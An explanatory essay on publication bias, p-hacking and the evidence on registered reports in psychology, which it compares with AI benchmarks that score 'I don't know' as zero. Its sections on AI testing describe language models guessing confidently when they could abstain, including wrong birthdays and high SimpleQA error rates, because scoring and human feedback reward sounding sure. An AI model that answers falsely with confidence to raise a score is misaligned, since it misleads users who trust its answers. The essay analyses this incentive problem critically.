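# What scientific publishing reform can teach AI evaluation about rewarding honest non-answers

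## What do null results in science and "I don't know" in AI tests have in common?

A null result is a finding that does not support the hypothesis tested, either because there is no effect or because the study could not detect one. For example, a drug trial might find that treated patients recover no faster than patients on a placebo. Null results are a normal and useful part of research, since a doctor who hears about that trial can stop prescribing the drug. But journals have long preferred papers that confirm a hypothesis, and researchers need publications to get jobs and grants. Reformers' best-known attempt to change this is the registered report, an article that a journal accepts in principle after referees review the study plan and before the results exist.

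People who test AI language models have a similar difficulty with the answer "I don't know". They rely mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. A simple benchmark might be 1,000 trivia questions with one point for each correct answer. On most benchmarks, a model scores zero for answering "I don't know" and zero for a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise its score. Some researchers now want scoring that rewards honest non-answers. Publishing reformers tried something close to this earlier, and other researchers measured what happened. How far their experience can guide AI testing depends on how similar the two problems are.

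### How journals came to favour positive results

Publication bias is the tendency for a study's chance of publication to depend on what it found. If an editor accepts a paper showing that a new teaching method raised test scores, and would have rejected the same study had the scores stayed flat, that is publication bias. The usual account blames editors and referees. But scientists also do it to themselves, as Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, point out, by never submitting results that fall short of statistical significance. (By the usual convention a result is significant when chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time.)

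The file drawer is the stock of studies that researchers finished but never published, often because the results were null. The flat-scores study would belong there if its author wrote it up and left it in a folder. Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, described the worst case, in which journals are full of the 5% of studies that reached significance by chance and the drawers are full of the 95% that did not. Nobody can look inside the drawers, so this was not an estimate. Rosenthal proposed bounding the damage by calculating how many unseen null results a published conclusion could tolerate.

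The suspicion was already twenty years old by then. Rosenthal cited a 1959 article by T. D. Sterling on publication decisions and significance tests. *Positive result rates in psychology* (Scheel, 2019) lists Sterling among those who found an exceptionally high rate of positive results in psychology papers.

*“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli, 2010) used a much broader sample, drawn at random from an index of 10,837 journals covering nearly every discipline. Of 2,434 papers that stated they tested a hypothesis, 2,045 (84%) reported full or partial support for it. The share ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry.

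A high rate does not prove bias by itself. Psychologists may mostly test hypotheses that are true. Fanelli also knew each paper's discipline when classifying it, so expectation could have influenced the coding. But the psychology figure is hard to believe because of statistical power, a study's chance of detecting an effect that exists. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, gathered 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Mean power to detect a small effect was 0.24, with no sign of improvement over the period. At that level, a field would miss small effects about three times in four even if all its hypotheses were true. Larger effects are easier to detect, so the two figures do not strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile unless many null results are missing from the literature.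 Scheel draws the same inference.

*A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* describes a later count in which Fanelli coded 4,656 papers by hand and found that the share reporting positive results had risen from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007. The number of negative results did not fall over those years, but the number of positive results grew faster. When Scheel applied Fanelli's method to psychology papers from 2013 to 2018, the positive share was 96% in ordinary articles and under half in registered reports.

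### One hundred studies of a false hypothesis

Suppose a supplement does not improve memory, and 100 teams each test it using the 5% significance threshold. On average, five teams will get a significant result by chance and 95 will get a null result. If journals publish all 100 papers, a reader sees five positive results in a hundred, about what chance would produce, and draws the right conclusion. If journals publish only the significant results, the reader sees five positive papers from five independent teams. The literature as a whole is then wrong, even though nobody has cheated and each paper may describe its own data accurately.

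Real fields also test some true hypotheses, but most of their published results can still be false. Suppose, for illustration, that ten hypotheses in a hundred are true and that studies have the average power of 0.24. The ten true hypotheses yield 2.4 significant results on average and the 90 false ones yield 4.5, so about 65% of published results are false. Seven or eight real effects go unpublished as null results because the studies were too weak to detect them.

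In both versions each team runs one test and accepts the result. A team can improve its odds of a positive result by p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting those that reach statistical significance. For example, a team that finds no effect on memory overall might check women, the over-sixties and poor sleepers separately, then write up only the over-sixties. *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a published lecture, calculates the risk for a study with four measures, assuming they are unrelated. The chance that none of them reaches significance by luck is $0.95^4 = 0.815$, which leaves an 18.5% chance of at least one false positive. With ten unrelated outcome measures, Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations gave a false-positive rate of roughly 40%, and larger samples did not reduce it. At that rate, about 40 teams in the supplement example would have something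 to publish, compared with five under honest testing.

It is less clear how much harm p-hacking does in practice. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) text-mined published papers and concluded that p-hacking is widespread. They also judged its effect to be weak relative to the real effects being measured, and unlikely to drastically change the consensus reached by pooling many studies.

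Publication, which *A manifesto for reproducible science* (2017) calls "the currency of academic science", earns researchers jobs, funding, promotion and tenure. Positive, novel and clean results are easier to publish than negative results or replications, so researchers have reason to produce them even if accuracy suffers. The manifesto cites a model by Munafò and Higginson in which the most rational strategy for career success is to spend most of one's effort seeking novel results in small studies with only 10–40% power, even though this is bad science.

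### Guessing on AI tests

An abstention, or non-answer, is a response such as "I don't know", in which a model declines to answer because it is unsure. Models often answer when they should abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

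Most tests are scored in a way that makes guessing sensible. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday. A blind guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while an abstention always scores zero. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses would give about 10 right answers and 3,640 wrong ones, while a model that always abstains would give neither. If only correct answers count, the guessing model scores higher. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring.

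These scores feed leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by benchmark score. According to OpenAI, two of its 2025 models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 24% and 22% right on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, so o4-mini would rank higher. But o4-mini abstained on only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. A buyer who saw only the accuracy scores would miss this nearly threefold difference in false answers. The two models differ in many ways, so this one comparison cannot establish that accuracy scoring taught o4-mini to guess.

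To abstain at the right moments, a model must be able to estimate how likely it is to be right. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The ordinary wording of answers is a poor substitute for such an estimate. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), only 24.7% of the models' wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1% of right ones, so hedges carried a little information. But answers without a hedge were still wrong 40.2% of the time, so a user who took plain wording as a sign of knowledge would often have been misled.

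### The shared structure, and two kinds of incentive

In both settings, one measure decides success, and it gives no credit for an honest null result or an "I don't know". Researchers therefore look for something publishable, such as a significant result in a subgroup, and training pushes models to guess, for example by giving a plausible date. This can happen without anyone intending it. Smaldino and McElreath simulated competing laboratories in which no scientist cheats. Methods vary between labs, other researchers copy the labs that publish most, and those labs' students found new labs. Methods still deteriorate and false discoveries multiply, and replication slows the decline without stopping it. Similarly, a language model can learn to guess without any wish to deceive if its developers keep adjusting it towards whatever scores well.

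In AI, one kind of incentive is what scoring and training reward a model for saying. Part of it comes from benchmarks. Another part comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), annotators often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. When they do, the training rewards sounding sure, whether or not a benchmark is involved.

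Companies also want their models to rank near the top of leaderboards. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the matter, writes that accuracy-only scoreboards dominate leaderboards and the documents developers publish with their models, and that this motivates developers to build models that guess. Tests that measure false answers exist, but Kalai and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Index report's observation that these tests have been slow to gain adoption in the field.

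Selective reporting and guessing can occur independently. If a developer ran a model on twenty benchmarks and published only the eight best scores, this would be a file-drawer problem, and better scoring of individual questions would not fix it. If another developer published every score, but all the tests gave no credit for abstention, the reporting would be complete and the tests would still reward guessing. In science, the same researcher usually produces a result and decides whether to report it, so a single reform can affect both decisions. In AI testing, the model produces the answers and other people decide which scores to publish. A lesson from journals about honest reporting may therefore apply to evaluators but not to a model's answers, or the reverse.

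This comparison still needs testing, because the same remedy may not work for null results and abstentions even though both go unrewarded. A scientist can read a journal's new policy and immediately choose a different study, whereas a model's habits change when developers retrain it or alter its instructions, and they may do neither. If the comparison holds, journals that stopped judging studies by their results should have started publishing more null results, and once tests penalize abstaining less, models should abstain more on the questions they would otherwise get wrong.

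## How do registered reports work, and how many journals and researchers use them?

A registered report is peer reviewed before and after the researchers collect data, and at the first review the journal commits to publishing it. Psychology journals introduced the format in 2013, and about 300 journals now offer it. Researchers have used it much less than that number suggests. By 2021, nearly three-quarters of the journals offering registered reports had not published one.

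### From study plan to published article

Suppose a team wants to test whether a supplement improves memory. For a registered report, it sends a journal a Stage 1 manuscript before running the trial, rather than a finished paper afterwards, as it would for an ordinary article. The manuscript contains the research question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, along with any pilot data. It must state how many people the team will recruit, which memory test is the main outcome, and how the team will analyse the scores. If a choice depends on the data, the team writes down a rule for making it, such as using one statistical test if the scores are evenly spread and another if they bunch at one end. According to *Registered Reports*, a guide from the Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that promotes the format, authors must also confirm that they have funding and ethics approval and could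 start promptly.

Referees then assess the question and the methods. Their advice can still change the study, whereas referees of an ordinary article often find serious flaws too late to fix them. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes how standards vary between journals. *PLOS Biology* and *Nature Human Behaviour* judge whether the question is important, while *Cortex* and *Royal Society Open Science* ask whether it is scientifically valid. Many journals require high statistical power, often 90%. A null result from such a study is much more informative than one from a small study that would probably have missed a real effect.

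Authors also specify quality checks that do not depend on whether the hypothesis is true. In the supplement trial, one check might be that most people did not get full marks on the memory test. If the test was that easy, the trial could not have detected an improvement, and the journal could reject the paper without favouring either result.

If the plan passes, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, which commits it to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the approved plan and interpret the results in line with the evidence. The authors usually register the plan in a repository, either publicly or under a temporary embargo. They start collecting data only after that.

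The team next adds its results and discussion to the approved introduction and methods, and submits the whole paper as a Stage 2 manuscript. Referees check whether the authors followed the plan, whether the quality checks succeeded and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They may not reconsider whether the study was worth doing or well designed. If a referee spots a flaw that everyone missed at Stage 1, the authors usually discuss it as a limitation. Rejection at Stage 2 is rare. Chris Chambers, a cognitive neuroscientist at Cardiff University and the format's best-known advocate, reported a Stage 2 rejection rate of zero at the three journals where he edited registered reports.

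The team can still look for effects it did not plan to test. If the supplement seemed to help only people over sixty, the team can report this in a separate section headed "Exploratory Analyses", so that readers know the idea came from the data. Referees may suggest more exploratory analyses, but the team need only run those that its conclusions would depend on.

### How the format changes a researcher's incentives

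In-principle acceptance stops a journal from favouring positive results and removes researchers' main reason to leave null results unpublished. The approved analysis plan makes p-hacking easier to spot. Because the hypotheses are already on file, researchers cannot present an unexpected finding as one they predicted. The power requirement discourages them from running many small studies and publishing only those that happen to find an effect. In a slide presentation, Bishop (2021) lists publication bias, p-hacking, after-the-fact hypotheses and low power as the four key causes of poor reproducibility, and matches each to a feature of the format.

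This example uses invented numbers to show how the payoffs change. Suppose publication is worth 100 points to a researcher, and the planned analysis has a 30% chance of giving a positive result. P-hacking raises that chance to 60% but takes away 5 points for the extra work and the risk to the researcher's reputation. An ordinary journal publishes 90% of the positive papers it receives and 20% of the null ones. A journal that has granted in-principle acceptance publishes 95% of the finished studies, whatever they found.

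| Expected points (invented numbers) | Honest reporting | P-hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary article | 41 | 57 |
| Registered report, after in-principle acceptance | 95 | 90 |

For an ordinary article, the honest researcher's chance of publication is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$. The p-hacker's chance is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$, or 57 points after the 5-point deduction for p-hacking. P-hacking therefore earns 16 points more than honesty. For a registered report it earns 5 points less, because a positive result no longer improves the chance of publication. The 90 points also depend on no referee noticing the p-hacking. A p-hacker whose paper failed the check against the plan would get nothing.

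Besides publication, a positive finding may bring citations, press coverage or the next grant. In this example, if those extras were worth more than about 18 points, researchers would again gain from p-hacking unless somebody caught it. The Stage 2 check therefore still matters after the journal has promised to publish, and outsiders can repeat it only if they can see the plan. Chambers and Tzavella cite a 2018 analysis in which only half of 70 adopting journals required authors to make the accepted plan public. After the Center for Open Science and *Cortex* changed their recommended guidelines, Chambers and Tzavella found that 87% of 213 journals required it.

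Researchers can also preregister a study, which means recording the plan publicly with no promise of publication. In the example, this would make p-hacking riskier but leave the honest researcher's payoff for an ordinary article at 41 points. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, an article on preclinical neuroscience, supports preregistering animal studies but argues that scientists have too little incentive to do it, whereas a registered report offers them a publication in return.

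Researchers can still cheat by running a study first and then submitting a plan for it. To guard against this, authors must certify when they collected the data and share time-stamped files, according to the Center for Open Science. Referees also tend to ask for changes to the design, which a team cannot make to a study it has already finished. Researchers could also withdraw a paper with a striking result and send it to a more prestigious journal. The Center acknowledges that nothing prevents this, although many journals respond by publishing a notice of withdrawal with the abstract of the original plan.

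### From parapsychology to psychology

In 1966, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested that referees judge research by its procedures alone. The first journal to try something similar was the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which covered research on psychic powers. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces the experiment to Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at the University of Utrecht. In a 1974 lecture, Johnson proposed that researchers write everything except the results and start work only after an editor had promised to publish. He then founded the journal with a colleague, Sybo Schouten, and from 1976 its policy called for decisions on manuscripts before data collection. The editors wanted to publish null results without creating "a graveyard for all 'unsuccessful' studies", and they reasoned that a study accepted for its design would deserve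 publication whatever its results.

The journal published registered reports alongside ordinary articles for about 17 years, but few people outside parapsychology noticed. Its version was looser than today's, with one round of review before data collection and none afterwards. The journal apparently did not keep the original plans, so Wiseman and colleagues could not check how closely authors had followed them.

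The modern format owes much to Chambers's irritation with ordinary peer review. In *A vaccine against bias*, Chambers recalls submitting a first paper in 1999, as a doctoral student, and having a referee object that "the methods are solid but the findings are not very important". Chambers joined the editorial board of the neuroscience and psychology journal *Cortex* in 2012 and proposed accepting studies before data collection. *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and *Perspectives on Psychological Science* launched its own, independently developed version the same year.

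Chambers later co-founded Peer Community in Registered Reports, which separates review from any single journal. Authors post their Stage 1 plan as a preprint, and the organisation arranges the review and, if it goes well, recommends the plan. It does the same for the Stage 2 manuscript. Authors can then publish in any journal that has agreed to accept these recommendations without further refereeing, so they don't have to start again if one journal turns them down. The organisation also addresses uneven editing by requiring its editors to pass a two-hour test on the format before handling submissions.

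### How many journals offer them

The number of journals offering registered reports rose quickly at first. In *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports*, Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2018) counted 91 in February 2018. Chambers (2019) reported in *Nature* that the total had passed 200 by 2019, and Chambers and Tzavella counted 295 in 2021.

The available counts suggest that the spread to new journals has slowed sharply since then, though they are not strictly comparable. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* put the number of journals offering registered reports above 300 in late 2021. In *Registered report adoption in academic journals*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found 278 in July 2023, but they counted only journals that accept registered reports as a regular option. The Center for Open Science listed "over 300" in June 2026, including journals that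 offered the format for a single special issue.

Journals that offer registered reports are also a small minority. Lin and colleagues found that between 0 and 7% of the journals offered the format, depending on the field, with the highest share in psychiatry and psychology. Among narrower specialities, experimental psychology had the highest share, at 34%. In medicine, economics and the social sciences the share was 1% or less, even though large projects in those fields had repeated published studies and often failed to get the same results.

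*Nature* adopted the format late. In 2023 it began accepting registered reports in cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences, but considered almost only confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses (Cambridge Neuroscience, *Nature welcomes Registered Reports*, 2023). In 2026 it opened the format to every discipline it covers, and researchers may now also propose studies that collect data on a large scale or compare methods (publisher's press release, *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines*, 2026). Its adoption matters because a journal this selective gives researchers a career reward that most adopting journals cannot. *Nature* can still be selective, but it has to choose based on the importance of the question and the quality of the plan.

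### How many researchers use them

Completed articles are a better measure of use than journal policies. Hardwicke and Ioannidis found 91 published registered reports in early 2018, Chambers reported about 200 in 2019, and Chambers and Tzavella counted 483 in 2021. Those 483 came from only 81 journals, an average of six each over about eight years. The totals lag behind interest in the format, since a study accepted in principle may take years to finish. Even so, authors do not necessarily use the format when a journal offers it.

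The latest of these totals is now five years old, and newer evidence is scarce. In *Limited Evidence on Current Uptake of Registered Reports*, Armstrong and Rothman (2025) searched the literature on the format's use by psychology journals and researchers and found little evidence.

*Nature is expanding Registered Reports to all the fields in which we publish* (2026) reports that *Nature* published its first completed registered report about three years after inviting them. William Brady, a social psychologist at Northwestern University, led the study, which changed the social-media feeds of 2,000 Bluesky users for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. The team had to hire a software engineer and run something like a start-up for a year, and Brady said that only the promise of publication made this feasible. The format can therefore make large projects with uncertain results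 worth starting.

The format also seems to appeal to junior researchers, who have the most to lose if no journal will publish a year's work. Chambers and Tzavella examined 141 Stage 1 submissions to four journals and found that doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers were first authors on 77%. At *Cortex*, where they could compare article types, early-career researchers were first authors on 78% of submitted registered reports and 67% of ordinary articles. The gap is modest and comes from one journal, but it counts against the worry that only well-established laboratories have the resources to use the format.

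### Why researchers still pass the format over

The most obvious drawback is the wait before data collection. The Center for Open Science estimates that a final Stage 1 decision takes about nine weeks on average, excluding the time authors spend on revisions. Chambers and Tzavella say that Stage 1 review typically delays a study by several months. A researcher on a one-year contract who waited three months would spend a quarter of it waiting to test any participants.

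Journals could shorten the wait by booking referees in advance. Under a proposal called scheduled review, authors send a short outline, and the editor recruits referees for a fixed date, perhaps six weeks later. The authors write the full plan in the meantime. The first round of review could then take days, although later rounds would take as long as before. In 2020, *Royal Society Open Science* recruited nearly 900 scientists willing to review plans for COVID-19 research within 24 to 48 hours of accepting a request. The pandemic was an unusual motive, though, and referees probably would not keep up that pace for routine work.

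Funding makes the delay worse. A team generally needs funding before it submits a plan, yet some grants require data collection to begin at once. The Center for Open Science advises researchers to use the months between winning a grant and its start date to have the plan reviewed. A more thorough remedy, first tried in 2017, is for a funder and a journal to review the proposal together and award the money and in-principle acceptance at the same time. Ethics approval can cause a similar problem, since a change requested by referees may send the team back to its ethics committee, and any changes the committee makes must then go to the journal. Chambers and Tzavella suggest adding ethics review to the joint process.

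Some researchers are not used to the format. Ben Meghreblian, a colleague of Chambers at Cardiff, regularly asks friends whether they have considered it for a new study. In *Registered Reports Community Feedback* (2023), he reports their usual answers: they have never written one and lack confidence, a senior colleague decides how the team works, or they are too busy for so much preparation. These are anecdotes from one advocate's friends, but faster review would not remove the obstacles they describe. Meghreblian's team built a website where authors and referees rate their experience at each journal, partly to find out what puts people off. Outside pressure may do more to persuade senior colleagues. The UK's 2021 assessment of university research, which helps determine public funding, named registered reports as an indicator of rigour, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation requires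 them in some funding schemes.

Registered reports work best when a scientist has a clear hypothesis and can plan the whole test in advance. In virology or chemical biology, the result of one experiment often determines the next within days, so waiting several weeks for review at each step would halt the work. Even a well-planned study can run into surprises. Brady's team found far fewer "toxic" posters on Bluesky than it had expected, and *Nature*'s editors acknowledge that being tied to a particular analysis can be a struggle.

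Experimental biologists have been slow to adopt the format. *PLOS Biology* launched its version in 2020 and published the first completed article two years later (Pariente, 2022, *Premiering pre-registration at PLOS Biology*). In *When and how is preregistration in experimental biology worth the effort?*, published in the same journal in November 2026, Amaral, Carneiro and colleagues describe the uptake of preregistration in the life sciences as still low. They examine what is holding it back and whether it could suit biologists better. Preregistration takes less effort than a registered report, since it involves no referees and no wait for a journal's decision. If biologists seldom do even that, slow journals cannot be the only reason that few of them use registered reports.

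For research that proceeds in steps, the Center for Open Science recommends adding experiments one at a time, with the journal guaranteeing to publish the completed part whatever happens next. Chambers and Tzavella propose letting referees follow a project online and approve each new experiment as the team designs it. This would suit fast-moving laboratories but require far more work from referees, who already review each registered report at least twice.

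These remedies would make registered reports easier to choose, but almost every journal that offers the format also accepts ordinary articles. A researcher who expects a striking result can submit an ordinary article and stay free to try several analyses, while one who fears a null result has more reason to seek a promise of publication first. Chambers and Tzavella think all clinical trials should be conducted and reported as registered reports, but they prefer to keep the format optional elsewhere because science also needs exploratory work. Where the format is optional, researchers who choose it may differ from others in the hypotheses they test and the care they take, which complicates any comparison of their results with those in ordinary articles.

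## Have registered reports reduced publication bias?

Registered reports present null results far more often than ordinary articles do. In psychology, where researchers have studied the format most, fewer than half of registered reports supported the first hypothesis they tested, compared with nearly all ordinary articles. Reduced publication bias probably explains much of the difference. But researchers choose which studies to submit as registered reports, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and no randomised trial has yet settled the matter. Preregistration alone seems to change the share of positive results much less.

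### Counting positive results

Scheel's 2019 count was an early version of *An Excess of Positive Results*, which Scheel published with Schijen and Lakens in 2021. They compared 71 registered reports in psychology that had appeared by November 2018 with 152 ordinary articles, drawn at random from papers containing phrases such as "test the hypothesis". They recorded whether each paper reported support for its first hypothesis, counting partial support as support. The share reporting support was 44% among registered reports and 96% among ordinary articles.

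For the 2019 count, Scheel had decided in advance that a gap of less than six percentage points would be too small to matter. The gap was more than 50 points. But there was no sign that the new format had improved the rest of the literature. The positive share in ordinary psychology articles was slightly higher than the 91.5% Fanelli had found in 2010 with the same method.

The comparison had some weaknesses. Only three of the journals in the sample published both kinds of article, so the registered reports might have come from journals with stricter standards for everything they print. Ordinary articles might also mention their successful hypotheses first. O'Mahony's doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023), addressed both problems. It matched each of 170 registered reports, mostly in psychology and health,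 with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, then coded every hypothesis in each paper. On average, registered reports found at least partial support for 46% of their hypotheses and ordinary articles for 78%. For full support, the figures were 35% and 62%.

This 32-point gap is smaller than the earlier one, and nearly all of the change is in the ordinary articles. A paper that confirms its first hypothesis may also report others that failed, so the 96% figure exaggerates how rarely null results are published. The gap is still large, even within the same journals. In both studies, the people coding the papers knew which were registered reports. Their expectations could have influenced how they coded doubtful cases, but are unlikely to have produced a difference this large.

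### Replications and careful authors

Many early registered reports were replications, which repeat a published study to check its result. A special issue of *Social Psychology* that used the format contained 15 articles reporting replications. Psychology journals had often rejected such studies, so a promise of publication was especially attractive to researchers planning one. According to O'Mahony, 58% of the registered reports in the 2021 comparison were replications, compared with fewer than 3% of the ordinary articles.

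Even well-run replications often fail. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, 2026) retested 274 positive claims from papers in 54 journals. For the typical claim, the replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but only 55% of the claims replicated. A journal that published every replication it received might therefore report positive results in around half of them, and comparing it with a journal of new findings would exaggerate the effect of the registered report format.

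But replications cannot explain most of the gap. In Scheel's 2019 count, 15 of 42 replications (36%) and 14 of 26 original studies (54%) were positive. With only 26 original studies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 71%, but even 71% is far below the 96% for ordinary articles. A gap also remains in O'Mahony's larger sample, where direct replications of other researchers' work made up 28% of the registered reports. Even if every hypothesis in those replications had failed, the remaining registered reports would have supported an average of 64% of their hypotheses, compared with 78% for ordinary articles.

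Researchers who choose registered reports may also be more careful than others. In a study described in Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary articles. Half of the ordinary articles had the same lead author as one of the registered reports, and the other half covered a similar topic in the same journal. Each reviewer read one registered report and one matched article, in random order, and rated the introduction and methods before seeing the results. On average, registered reports scored higher on all 19 criteria. Their advantage was substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality, but slight and uncertain for novelty.

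These ratings measure quality, not publication bias, and several of the researchers worked for the Center, which promotes the format. Soderberg and colleagues also checked whether papers gave a plan for choosing the sample size. According to O'Mahony, 90% of registered reports had one, compared with 29% of ordinary articles by the same authors and 17% of other ordinary articles. People who write registered reports therefore seem a little more careful in their other work, but they plan much more thoroughly when they write a registered report, presumably because the referees insist on it.

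### Riskier hypotheses

Chambers and Tzavella raised an objection that is harder to answer: researchers may use registered reports for ideas they doubt. If so, these reports would contain more null results even if journals treated every study fairly.

None of these comparisons measured how likely the authors thought their hypotheses were, so they cannot rule this out. But O'Mahony's data on manipulation checks provide some evidence against it. A manipulation check tests whether an experiment had its intended effect on the participants, such as whether a sad film made them sad. Among papers that included such checks, registered reports passed 77% of them on average and ordinary articles passed 95%. Researchers have little reason to choose a film they expect to fail, even when they doubt the main hypothesis, so risky hypotheses do not explain this gap well. More likely, authors leave failed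 checks out of ordinary articles or never publish the studies in which they failed. The evidence is thin, since only 57 registered reports and 62 ordinary articles had any checks, and replications may fail them more often because they use old materials on new people.

### Which combinations could produce 44% and 96%?

Simple arithmetic shows how much the choice of hypotheses would have to explain. If every study runs one test and every result is published, the share of positive results depends on the share of hypotheses that are true ($t$), the studies' power ($w$), and the rate at which false hypotheses give positive results ($\alpha$).

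$$\text{positive share} = t \times w + (1 - t) \times \alpha$$

Suppose 100 registered reports have 90% power, which many journals require, and a 5% false-positive rate. If 46 of the hypotheses are true, they produce about 41 positive results, and the 54 false ones produce about three more. Honest reporting would therefore give 44% positive results if a little under half of the hypotheses were true. Other combinations would give the same rate, such as 60% power with 71 true hypotheses.

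Reaching 96% positive results honestly is much harder. With 90% power, even a field that tested only true hypotheses would get 90% positive results. To reach 96%, about 97% of the hypotheses would have to be true and the studies would need about 99% power. In a group of fields that includes psychology, average power to detect a small effect was 24%.

The table shows what else could make 96% of published results positive. Its last column gives how many times higher the publication rate would have to be for positive results than for null ones. The first row assumes that ordinary studies test hypotheses as risky as those in registered reports, and that 56 of every 100 get a null result. If journals publish all 44 positive results, they would have to publish fewer than two of the null ones to reach 96%, which makes positive results about 30 times more likely to be published. The rows with p-hacking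 use the 40% false-positive rate that Stefan and Schönbrodt found for studies with ten outcome measures, and assume that p-hacking also detects some true effects that an honest analysis would miss.

| Assumptions about ordinary studies | True hypotheses | Power | False-positive rate | Positive before publication | Advantage needed to reach 96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hypotheses, honest analysis | 46% | 90% | 5% | 44% | 30 times |
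| Same hypotheses, p-hacking | 46% | 95% | 40% | 65% | 13 times |
| Safer hypotheses, honest analysis | 90% | 90% | 5% | 82% | 5 times |
| Safer hypotheses, honest analysis, weaker studies | 90% | 50% | 5% | 46% | 29 times |
| Safer hypotheses, p-hacking | 90% | 95% | 40% | 90% | 3 times |
| Almost certain hypotheses, almost perfect studies | 97% | 99% | 5% | 96% | None |

The choice of hypotheses could therefore explain much of the gap. If ordinary articles tested hypotheses that were true 90% of the time, and did so with high power, more than two-thirds of the gap would arise before any journal made a decision. Even then, positive results would need a considerable advantage in getting published to reach 96%, and a very large one if the studies had lower power, as many do. Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive, which makes 96% somewhat easier to reach because a hypothesis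 with several tests has several chances of partial support. But without a publication advantage, nearly all the hypotheses would still have to be true.

The gap is also a poor guide to how many published findings are false. An article in UnHerd (2020) suggested that, at face value, the comparison meant nearly half of ordinary results were "simply wrong". In the first row of the table, only about 6% of the positive results are false, and their published share looks suspiciously high because most null results are missing. In the second row, which adds p-hacking, about a third are false. Positive results make up 96% of the published literature in both rows, so that percentage alone cannot distinguish a mostly correct but incomplete literature from one with many errors.

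### Plans without a promise

Preregistered studies have a plan, but journals haven't promised to publish them. If a plan alone discouraged p-hacking, preregistered studies should also have fewer positive results than ordinary studies.

Early studies suggested that registered reports reduced publication bias. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) sampled 900 psychology articles from 90 journals and compared them with articles that had a registered plan. The median effect was 0.16 in the articles with plans and 0.36 in the others, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. The articles with plans also had a smaller share of positive results, and Toth and colleagues found a similar difference in 2021. But Pick, Takola and colleagues point out in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* that both teams grouped registered reports with ordinary preregistered studies,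 so the registered reports could have produced much of the difference.

Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) excluded registered reports and compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 non-preregistered studies on related topics from the same years. The share of positive results was 69% with preregistration and 68% without it. (Pick and colleagues give the same percentages but mislabel them as null results.) Effects were slightly smaller in the preregistered studies, at 0.29 compared with 0.36, but the difference was not statistically significant.

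| Comparison | Type of planned study | Positive, planned | Positive, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| O’Mahony | Registered reports | 46% | 78% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both types | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both types | 48% | 66% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistration only | 69% | 68% |

These teams counted positive results differently, so comparing the two figures within a row is safer than comparing rows. The difference between the two figures shrinks as registered reports make up less of the planned group, and it disappears when the group includes none.

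The last row leaves open whether preregistration has an effect. For preregistered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted only the hypotheses in the plan. For the others, they counted nearly every result in the results section, because they expected to have trouble identifying the main hypotheses. Minor results are less likely to be positive, so this probably lowered the share of positive results for ordinary studies and may have hidden a real difference. Because of chance, the true rate for the preregistered studies could also have been anywhere from roughly 55% to 79%, so the study may have missed a moderate effect.

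Preregistered studies had a median sample of 216 people, compared with 116 for non-preregistered studies, and 55% of them based their sample size on a power calculation, compared with 23%. Larger samples help researchers detect true effects, so a rise in true positives could have offset a fall in false ones. However, the two groups still had about the same share of positive results when van den Akker and colleagues adjusted for sample size.

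Economists have looked for p-hacking more directly, by checking whether too many published results fall just past the threshold for significance and too few just short of it. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics for signs of p-hacking and publication bias. According to Pick and colleagues, preregistered studies avoided p-hacking only when they had a specific analysis plan, particularly one with a power calculation. A registry entry that names one questionnaire and one statistical test, rather than just saying the trial will measure "wellbeing", keeps the researcher from choosing among a dozen measures later.

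### Departures from the plan

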